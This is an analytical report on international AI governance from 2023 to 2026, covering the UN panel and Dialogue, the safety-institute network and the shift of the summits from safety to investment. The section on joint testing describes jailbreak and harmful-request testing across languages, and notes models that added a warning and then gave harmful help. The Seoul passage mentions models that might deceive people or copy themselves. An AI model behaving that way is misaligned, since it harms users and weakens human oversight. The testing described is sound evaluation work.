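The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report. According to the report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. An inspectorate for frontier AI would therefore do most of its work in those two countries and would need the consent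 of both.

The panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. Advocates of an agency can cite the report, but the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work.

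### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside other UN conferences and alternating between Geneva and New York. The advisory body had wanted it to meet twice a year. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups take part. The panel presents its report, ministers speak, and participants discuss set themes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. The Dialogue belongs on the second step of the scale, discussing policy.

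El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Accounts differ on whether the United States was there. Aneja and Gupta (2026) write of its "absence" in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, whereas Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser gave a speech in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. The second account is more specific and probably right, though a speech by an adviser is limited participation.

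Guterres used the occasion to ask for more than the Dialogue can deliver, since it is only a forum for discussion. In a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired one of the discussions, recalls him stressing common baselines for frontier AI systems and "common methods to verify them". Verification is on the fifth step of the scale, and he had already raised it three years earlier, in 2023.

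The session produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
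- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Verification is not among them. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The advisory body had left open what sort of institution AI needs, and six months of consultations and a world conference brought the question no closer to an answer.

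The consultations before Geneva help explain this. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Only governments can found an intergovernmental agency. For many of them, the pressing problem is having too little AI, and an inspectorate would not help with that unless it also provided benefits, as the IAEA did.

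### Was the UN short of money?

The advisory body itself linked the lack of an agency to money, writing that states had little enthusiasm for paying for an expensive new organisation. The UN's own cash shortage is a separate possible explanation, but the dates are evidence against it.

The shortage is real. In May 2025, member states owed $2.4 billion to the regular budget, which pays for the UN's core work, according to UN Geneva's *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025). Guterres had launched a savings programme called the UN80 Initiative that March, and Macao News links it to a cut of roughly 7% in the 2026 budget. About 2,900 posts were cut on 1 January 2026, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Later that month, Guterres warned ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse". The United States then owed nearly $2.2 billion, including its bill for that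 year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The UN's finances did not improve much over the following months. On 30 June the General Assembly suspended a rule that had obliged the UN to return unspent money to its members, even money it had never received. A day later its finance chief still said, "We don't have cash beyond August," according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China also owed about $430 million for the year. Washington has since planned a $725 million payment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. That would cover about a third of the January debt.

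Most of this came too late to explain why there is no agency. The April 2024 draft of the Compact left one out, and the advisory body declined to recommend one in its final report that September. Both came before the savings programme and the mass loss of posts. The UN already had cash problems before 2025, and these may have contributed to a general reluctance, but an agency would not necessarily have depended on the UN's budget. The IAEA has its own statute and members, who pay for it separately, and governments that wanted an AI agency could have founded one in the same way.

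Lack of money better explains why the existing bodies are so limited. The drafters dropped the secretariat between March and June 2025, just as the savings programme began and the cash warnings became more urgent. The timing is only suggestive, because "within existing resources" is a stock phrase in UN texts and already appeared in the Compact's June 2024 draft, in a paragraph about advice on human rights. Under the resolution, the panel and the Dialogue must rely on a shrinking Secretariat and on voluntary contributions, which donors must make public.

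### A first stage or a substitute?

Supporters of an agency can see the panel and the Dialogue as its first stage. The advisory body partly shared this view. It proposed that the panel could commission research on whether an agency had become necessary and that governments could use the Dialogue to share incident reports. States rarely accept inspections before they agree on what the danger is, and a panel with members from every region may persuade governments that distrust assessments written in Washington or London. The Dialogue has also brought nearly every government into regular talks, including many that other AI forums leave out.

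The resolution gives less support to this view than the advisory body's report does. The Assembly did not ask the panel to study an agency or name any level of risk at which states would reconsider one. It told the panel to be non-prescriptive, and the co-chairs have read that instruction strictly, so the panel is unlikely to say that the time for inspections has come, even though it is the body best placed to do so. A planned brief on how well different governance instruments work may come closest. The Dialogue's list of topics omits incident reports, and the drafters removed the provision for a separate resolution, which would have been the most natural route to something stronger.

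The two bodies may also serve as a political substitute for an agency. A government that faces calls for oversight can now answer that the UN already has a panel and a forum, and it gives up nothing by taking part. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue", without the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want it to develop mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines, which would require the governments that chose its weak mandate in 2025 to rewrite that mandate.

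On present evidence, the two bodies are working as a substitute for an international agency, although nothing in their mandates prevents them from becoming the first stage of one. The drafts contain no proposal for an agency, so it would be too strong to say that states designed the two bodies to block one. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs must then seek the common understandings the resolution calls for. These will go to the review of the Compact in September 2027, where the General Assembly can strengthen both bodies, leave them as they are or let them lapse.

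## Why did governments link national safety institutes instead of founding an inspectorate?

The UN's scientific panel and dialogue cannot test AI models. Governments that wanted to test models began setting up their own institutes in November 2023 and linked them in a network a year later. The General Assembly created the UN bodies nearly two years after the first institutes were set up. The institute network is the closest thing governments built in this period to the inspectorate that OpenAI's founders had in mind, because its staff examine AI systems. But they examine only what developers agree to show them or what anyone can download.

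### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at Sunak's Bletchley Park summit. Both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves, TIME reported. Japan and Singapore followed within months, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council.

On 21 May 2024, at a second AI summit, held in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link national safety institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It lists steps the signatories "may" take, such as sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, and designing tests together. The text does not oblige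 governments to take any of these steps or companies to hand over models. The UK government nonetheless announced the same day that the agreement had "committed nations to work together".

The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join, and Kenya joined without having signed. China was not a member, though before the launch IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* had treated the inclusion of China, and of AI companies, as open questions.

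The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" in its mission statement. The United States was the first chair, and the members agreed to work on AI safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. The fullest account of their plans is the launch fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute.

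Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research, mainly on the risks of synthetic content (images, sound and text made with AI), such as fraud and sexual imagery. The US aid agency promised $3.8 million, part of it for general work on AI in poorer countries, and the Knight Foundation promised $3 million. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists finance, and the Omidyar Network supplied the rest. The $11 million total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money. None of the pledges funded a secretariat or shared testing staff, which an agency would have needed from the start.

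### How a joint test worked

The network has published three joint tests. The second, from February 2025, shows most clearly how the institutes divided the work. Their staff wanted to know whether the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests hold up in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

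1. The institutes chose two models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. Both have open weights, which means that anyone can download and run them.
2. They collected about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They then translated these into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
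3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models in all ten languages, using its own testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups.
4. Another AI model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable.
5. Staff at the institutes graded the answers by hand, each institute taking one to three languages. Where they disagreed with the AI grader, the human grade counted.

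On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by up to 10–15%. Both models did worst at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, one model did about 14% worse in English than in its best non-English language.

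The AI grader's ratings differed from the human graders' more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Most often, the model had opened its answer with a warning and then given the harmful help anyway, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

These figures come from a single run in each language, with few graders, and the institutes considered them less important than what they learned about method. The institutes also did not disclose which model was which, so readers know that one company had clearly weaker safeguards but not whether it was Mistral or Google. Unlike IAEA inspectors, the institutes had no board to report to, and neither company had broken a rule.

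The institutes did not need the companies' permission either, since the models were already public. Nor did they need it for the pilot test in November 2024, which used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. But they could not use the network to demand an unreleased model, inspect a company's training records or order it to repair a weak safeguard. The EU's AI Office has separate powers over companies under European law, which the other members do not share. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that, outside the EU's powers, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

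In July 2025 the network published a more ambitious test, on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed an average of 46% of tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information, and another passed 23%. Those rates overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent could also fail by being unable to complete a harmless task. One of the agents ran on a closed model, which the public cannot download, but again the institutes did not name it. They used two open models for separate cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office ran some of those tests, alongside the British and Australian institutes, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*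 (2025).

### Why this form suited governments

Governments did not explain, either in Seoul or in the American fact sheet, why they had not founded an inspectorate. Several already had institutes, but nobody had written a treaty for an agency, so they never had to choose between two drafts. Their reasons have to be inferred from how the network benefited them and what it let them avoid.

The clearest advantage of a network was speed. It went from a statement of intent to a first meeting in six months, whereas the IAEA's statute needed eighteen ratifications. Governments did not have to ask their parliaments to approve a treaty, agree on voting rules or choose a headquarters. Each government could also redirect its own institute without asking the others, as the United States later did.

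Governments also kept control of the most sensitive work. At the San Francisco launch, the United States announced a purely American taskforce to test models for dangers in nuclear, biological and chemical security, cybersecurity and military affairs. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and other bodies, and one of its aims was to maintain American leadership in AI. An international inspectorate would look for many of the same dangers. The American government was willing to compare test results in Swahili and Yoruba with nine partners, but it gave national security testing to its own agencies. That decision, made under the Biden administration, is the strongest evidence that control mattered to the American government.

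Voluntary agreements also produced some access quickly. By June 2023 Sunak had promises of early access from three leading developers, without passing a law. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still works with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum. Compulsory inspection would have required governments to legislate at home first, or to give foreign officials powers over their companies that their own officials lacked. Sunak said in October 2023 that he would not rush to regulate, so he was unlikely to support giving foreign officials such powers.

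Membership was easier to settle among countries that already trusted one another. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argued that allies can cooperate most deeply on AI because the United States and China both treat it as a matter of national security and competitiveness, and that wider bodies have less common ground. It called attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature" and favoured many overlapping groups, which can adapt quickly and carry on if one fails. This is a good argument for sharing test methods among allies, but a less persuasive one against inspection, since states usually want inspectors for the countries they do not trust.

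The institutes can still test Chinese models despite China's absence, since many have open weights. The AI Security Institute has tested the cyber capabilities of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and found them similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But testing a downloaded model reveals little about what a Chinese company is training now, and Chinese officials have no comparable access to closed American models. If the two governments ever agreed to limit development, neither could rely on the network to check that the other was complying.

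### Is shared measurement a step towards verification?

Critics can object that none of this is verification, the fifth step of the scale. Companies grant access voluntarily, so they can also refuse, restrict or end it, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Often there is also no promise to verify, because developers have made no commitments to the network.

Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods, repeat their tests and publish their findings without undue influence from developers or whoever supplies the equipment. They add that many rigorous audits require more than seeing a model's inputs and outputs. They also found that members of the network do not share control equally. Britain and Singapore had a leading role in all three joint tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for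 the agent test, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The public reports may omit some of what members did, and Canada may have preferred its role. Still, a government that contributes translations and tasks while another runs the tests has to take the results largely on trust, and an inspectorate is supposed to remove that need.

Defenders of the network can reply that inspectors cannot verify an AI system's safety until there are reliable ways to measure it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee cooperation. The joint tests support this reply. In the agent test, AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases,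 depending on the grader and the language. The human graders also disagreed with each other about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A government could reasonably refuse to let an inspector penalise a company based on measurements like these.

The reply works well for rules about how a model behaves, but less well for the scheme OpenAI's founders proposed, which relied partly on tracking computing power and energy. An inspector can count chips in a data centre without knowing whether a model's refusal in Telugu was acceptable. Governments could also have given their institutes a legal right to examine new models while improving their tests, and they could have agreed in Seoul to work towards such a right. The need for better measurement explains why an inspectorate could not have judged models reliably in 2024,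 but not why the network's founders made no plan for what should follow once measurement improved.

### The summits' own scientific report

The summits also produced a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report. It grew out of the expert panel that Sunak proposed in October 2023. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. He presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024, and the full report followed in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* draws on the 2026 edition to argue that current AI evaluations fall short.

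Bengio now also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, which works differently from the Safety Report. The General Assembly decided the panel's membership and remit, whereas Britain alone set the report's procedure and gave Bengio full control of the text. Advisers from thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, as the Irish adviser did, finding the interim report "excessively negative" in tone. The report covered only general-purpose AI and, unlike the UN panel, only its risks. It relied on published sources, so it could not include companies' confidential data.

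This arrangement made Bengio's Safety Report quicker to produce and more detailed about advanced AI, but somewhat less legitimate, because most of the countries involved were rich. Pouget and colleagues wanted both kinds of report to continue, and they suggested the institute network as a possible host for the Safety Report. That would have brought together testing and scientific assessment, the third and first steps of the scale, but it would not have given either any authority over developers.

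### New names and narrower work

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes this as a sharper focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

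In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has the same ten members, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government said the change reflected the network's evolving priorities and stressed that public trust would help people and businesses adopt AI.

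Canada and Singapore kept the word "safety" in the names of their institutes, and Australia contributed to the network's recent work through an Australian AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The United States stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, although it had taken no part in the agent test. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests". China would be unlikely to admit inspectors from a body in which a leading member describes its aims this way.

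The network's work has also moved from running tests towards advising others on how to run them. In February 2026 the members published the practices they had agreed on in San Diego, along with questions they had not settled. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that assess models for businesses and governments.

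The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), deals with automated tests, mostly of what a model is able to do. It explains how to define what a test should measure, choose suitable questions, draw out a model's best performance and find errors in the test itself. The members left several harder kinds of test for possible later publications:

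- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents on long tasks;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, compared with an internet search, for example.

These tests would be most relevant to the UN advisory body's conditions for reconsidering an agency, such as the prospect of systems that people cannot control. The members plan to work on agents next. Adan and colleagues looked for joint tests published up to October 2026 and found none after the agent test of July 2025.

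## How did the AI summits turn from safety to investment?

The AI safety institutes and their network grew out of a series of summits on advanced AI. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. At Bletchley they warned that AI could do catastrophic harm. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and investment dominated the week governments adopted it.

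The French organisers of the Paris summit moved safety out of the centre of the agenda in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The change therefore began before the new American vice-president, JD Vance, announced at the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### The four declarations

Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Later summits covered a much broader agenda. The table compares what governments agreed at each summit.

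| Summit | Who signed | Severe risks named | Main commitments | Institutions proposed or supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | Shared research and national policies based on risk | A research network |
| Seoul | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | A network of safety institutes |
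| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | None | Wider access to AI; study of its effects on work and energy | A platform for public interest AI; the UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain and China | None | Voluntary principles and shared resources | Several voluntary platforms |

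Governments described the dangers of AI in most detail at the Seoul summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns but does not describe how a disaster might happen. In Seoul, ministers recognised that a model might help a terrorist group obtain a biological weapon, or might deceive people and copy itself without permission. Their statement is reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024).

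The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. This was the most useful promise of the summit series, because an inspectorate would need similar thresholds to decide which models to inspect.

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they named were those "to information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content.

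In New Delhi, governments mostly "took note" of voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times. The governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" but didn't mention any particular danger.

Counts of four words in the official texts show the same change. They include section headings and compounds such as "risk-based", but not titles or lists of signatories.

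| Text | Safety | Risk(s) | Innovation | Investment(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 12 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul, leaders | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers | 20 | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Paris | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter than Bletchley's, but not by nearly enough to explain the drop in uses of "safety". One of the four uses in the Paris text is in the name of the Bletchley summit. More surprisingly, the last column shows that governments hardly mentioned investment in any of these texts. The declarations show the turn away from safety, but the turn towards investment happened mainly in announcements that leaders and companies made around the summits.

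### When France changed the agenda

The summits' names changed before their focus did. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) noted that South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the title of its summit. The ministers who met there still wrote the most safety-minded text of the four summits. On 21 May 2024, the leaders in Seoul declared that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The American and British governments both signed that declaration, more than five months before Donald Trump won the presidential election and eight months before DeepSeek released R1.

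Anne Bouverot, Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the new name in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) in July 2024, before the American election. She thought the word "safety" tended to focus on the risks and so held people back. "Action" was meant to show that governments were not meeting just for the sake of it. Her main goal was "public interest AI", by which she meant helping countries without a strong AI industry to get computing power, data and training.

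Bouverot had not given up on safety altogether. She wanted to take stock of what companies had already promised, but not to seek more voluntary commitments. When her interviewer objected that voluntary commitments basically mean no one is checking, she replied that the way forward was to set technical standards and publish how each company measured up to them. She also thought most test results should be public, except those concerning national security. These measures would have made companies accountable to some extent, but they fell far short of inspection.

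Five days after that interview appeared, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks from frontier models. He traced this to a government commission that Bouverot had co-chaired, which reported to Macron in March 2024. Its members largely dismissed the risks as hype and suspected that governments and companies were citing the risks to justify rules that would protect the leading firms, most of them American. When the Biden administration required American computing providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, the commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and spy on them.

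France had its own AI industry to protect. Its best-known AI company, Mistral, relied heavily on open models, and Macron had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. Pouget recalls that France nearly sank the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. So French officials resisted the safety agenda partly because they associated it with American power, and did so before the American government turned against it.

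Five working groups, with more than 700 participants in all, met regularly from the summer of 2024 to prepare the Paris summit, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). They covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety fell under "trust in AI", and Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* described safety as no longer the central pillar of the event.

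The joint statement came later, so American influence on its wording is harder to rule out. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), EU member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and received the final version on 4 February. The first meeting took place six days before 20 January, when Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1. But French officials already knew that Trump would be president, and they might have softened the later drafts in the hope of an American signature. The Council mentions only revisions in response to its own delegations.

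Vance's speech came too late to affect the text. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had approved the text by the evening of 6 February, and he spoke on 11 February.

### Money, Vance and two refusals

French officials were open about their economic aims. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that on 5 February Bouverot told a committee of the French parliament that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. One deputy wondered whether a session on "efficient" AI governance had taken its title from Elon Musk's new Department of Government Efficiency in Washington. Bouverot answered that the organisers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier, and not for political reasons.

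Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the two largest sums. His was €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France, and hers was a €200 billion plan for the EU. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told deputies in March that €50 billion of the European money would be public, including €20 billion for giant facilities to train large models (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She said a new foundation, Current AI, would start with €400 million for public interest projects and open tools. In her account of the summit, she mentioned no sum for testing frontier models.

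Safety had already lost its central place in 2024, when the organisers decided on a broader summit. Events in January 2025 probably contributed to the size and prominence of the investment figures, and may have made Paris more of an investment contest. On the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and DeepSeek's success then drew attention to China. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the March hearing, listed the French and European sums straight after these two events and said the sums showed that Europe was not being left behind.

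Vance made the break with Bletchley explicit. He told the other leaders that he was there to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would be won by building, not by hand-wringing over safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also criticised European rules that applied to American technology companies and cautioned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes.

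The United States and Britain then declined to sign the joint statement. Vance's speech is the best guide to the American reasons. The statement was not binding, but its signatories called for AI to be "inclusive" and "sustainable" and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and neither position fit his argument. A British government spokesperson gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

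Judging by the text alone, the British complaint was fair. A country that had organised a summit on catastrophic risk could reasonably find the Paris statement thin. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less about global governance and hardly more about national security. This suggests that Britain's stated reason was not its only one. Saint-Paul's explanation was that the United States wanted to keep its lead whatever the consequences and Britain wanted to leave itself room to grow. Chappaz was more diplomatic, noting that Britain had been closely involved in the preparations and that France still hoped to win it over.

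### A missed opportunity or a wider coalition?

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted governments to treat the risks of advanced AI with more urgency. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that Britain's attempt to create a permanent series of safety summits was already failing before Paris. In its account, as more governments became interested in AI, they stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety, and eventually the French "took it off the table entirely".

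Chappaz called the summit an immense success. She said that France had invited countries from all over the world, not only those that develop leading models, because AI should benefit everyone and a few large companies should not control it. Pouget had recognized before the summit that many governments worried most about missing the benefits of AI, so a host that offered openness and innovation would appeal to them more than one that talked about future dangers.

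The rise in signatories, from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, partly supports the organisers. But the hosts also invited more countries, so the agenda can't explain the whole rise. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed at Bletchley, so its focus on safety hadn't kept developing countries away. And although more countries signed in Paris, the United States did not.

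The United States returned to endorsing the summit declaration in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited the summit with a $200 billion boost to investment, but found it "thinner on binding commitments". Some participants had hoped that countries other than the United States and China would gain more influence over AI, and they left with mixed feelings. The US and Chinese governments could easily endorse the declaration because it required no one to act. Broad agreement had not always required such a weak text, since both governments had also signed the Bletchley declaration, which referred to catastrophic harm.

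The critics' best evidence is that ministers in Seoul said they wanted proposals on thresholds in time for Paris, and the Paris statement has none. The organisers could have fitted thresholds into a broader agenda by discussing them under one of their five themes and offering poorer countries computing power and training under another. Pouget had advised something like this in July 2024. He thought France needed a positive plan for dealing with risks, and he warned that going back on earlier agreements would antagonise its allies.

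### Was a summit ever a route to an agency?

No declaration from any of the four summits proposed an international AI agency. At Bletchley, when the idea was most popular, governments referred five times to working through "existing" forums and other initiatives. The leaders in Seoul supported "supervisory bodies" alongside safety institutes, but only as institutions that individual participants might create or expand. The summits stayed on the second step of the scale, which is discussing policy.

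Before the summit, the French organisers ruled out a single body. They described existing governance as piecemeal, but wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that "one single governance initiative is not the answer." They wanted to coordinate existing initiatives, and 70 partners, including governments, companies and campaign groups, were to survey what was needed. Kerry and colleagues, who also preferred a network to a central body, quoted the line about a single initiative from the summit's website on the day the summit opened.

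In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group that works on extreme risks from technology, told the French organisers that it wanted the Paris summit to lead to a flexible and effective international structure for regulating AI. No government took up the request in the joint statement.

The Paris summit therefore removed a forum rather than a plan for an agency, but the forum might still have mattered. If ministers had agreed on thresholds for severe risk, they would then have had to ask who should check whether a model had crossed one, and an international body was one possible answer. Leicht would doubt they could have got that far, because he thinks neither the United States nor China had enough to gain from rules the other could accept.

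The safety summits were also easy to redirect because they had no treaty or permanent staff, and each host chose its own title and themes. Neither Britain nor France had to negotiate a mandate, so Britain could focus on frontier risks in 2023 and France could give them less prominence in 2025.

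## How much did the change of US administration matter?

There is little reason to think that the new administration killed the idea of an international AI agency, because there is no sign that Joe Biden's officials ever supported one. They wanted shared principles and voluntary commitments, and in 2024 they privately opposed even a UN scientific panel. Under the new administration, Vance told other governments in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. That September, another senior American official told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

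### What the Biden administration supported

Biden's diplomats had an early chance to back an agency on 18 July 2023, when Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity. Jeffrey DeLaurentis spoke for the United States later in the debate. In the official record, the United Nations' *9381st meeting* (2023), he praises a UN conference on AI, describes voluntary American guidelines for managing risk, and asks states to endorse a declaration on military AI, but does not mention the entity. His silence is weak evidence of the administration's position, since he may have had no instructions on the point.

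Three days later, Biden announced voluntary commitments on safety and security from seven American AI companies. He went further in an executive order that October, which required developers of powerful systems to share their safety test results with the US government. The order also called for "a strong international framework" to manage the risks of AI, but it did not require companies to report to an international body.

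The Biden administration then took the lead at the UN, which the richest governments had until then avoided as a forum for AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). American diplomats circulated a draft General Assembly resolution in December 2023, and more than 120 countries had co-sponsored it by the time the Assembly adopted it in March 2024. In *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024), Harris said that she and Biden were "committed to establishing and strengthening international rules and norms". But the resolution contained only goals and principles and did not start work on a treaty, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), in the American Journal of International Law, points out.

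The best evidence of what the Biden administration would not accept is a confidential paper it sent to other governments at the UN. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reports that the administration called any plans for new panels, funds or other UN mechanisms "premature". It was responding to the UN advisory body, whose members had briefed governments on 25 March. The administration doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. It thought existing UN agencies could deal with AI in their own fields, with the Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, considering its use in food security. It also warned other governments not to read the March resolution as a call for new UN agencies.

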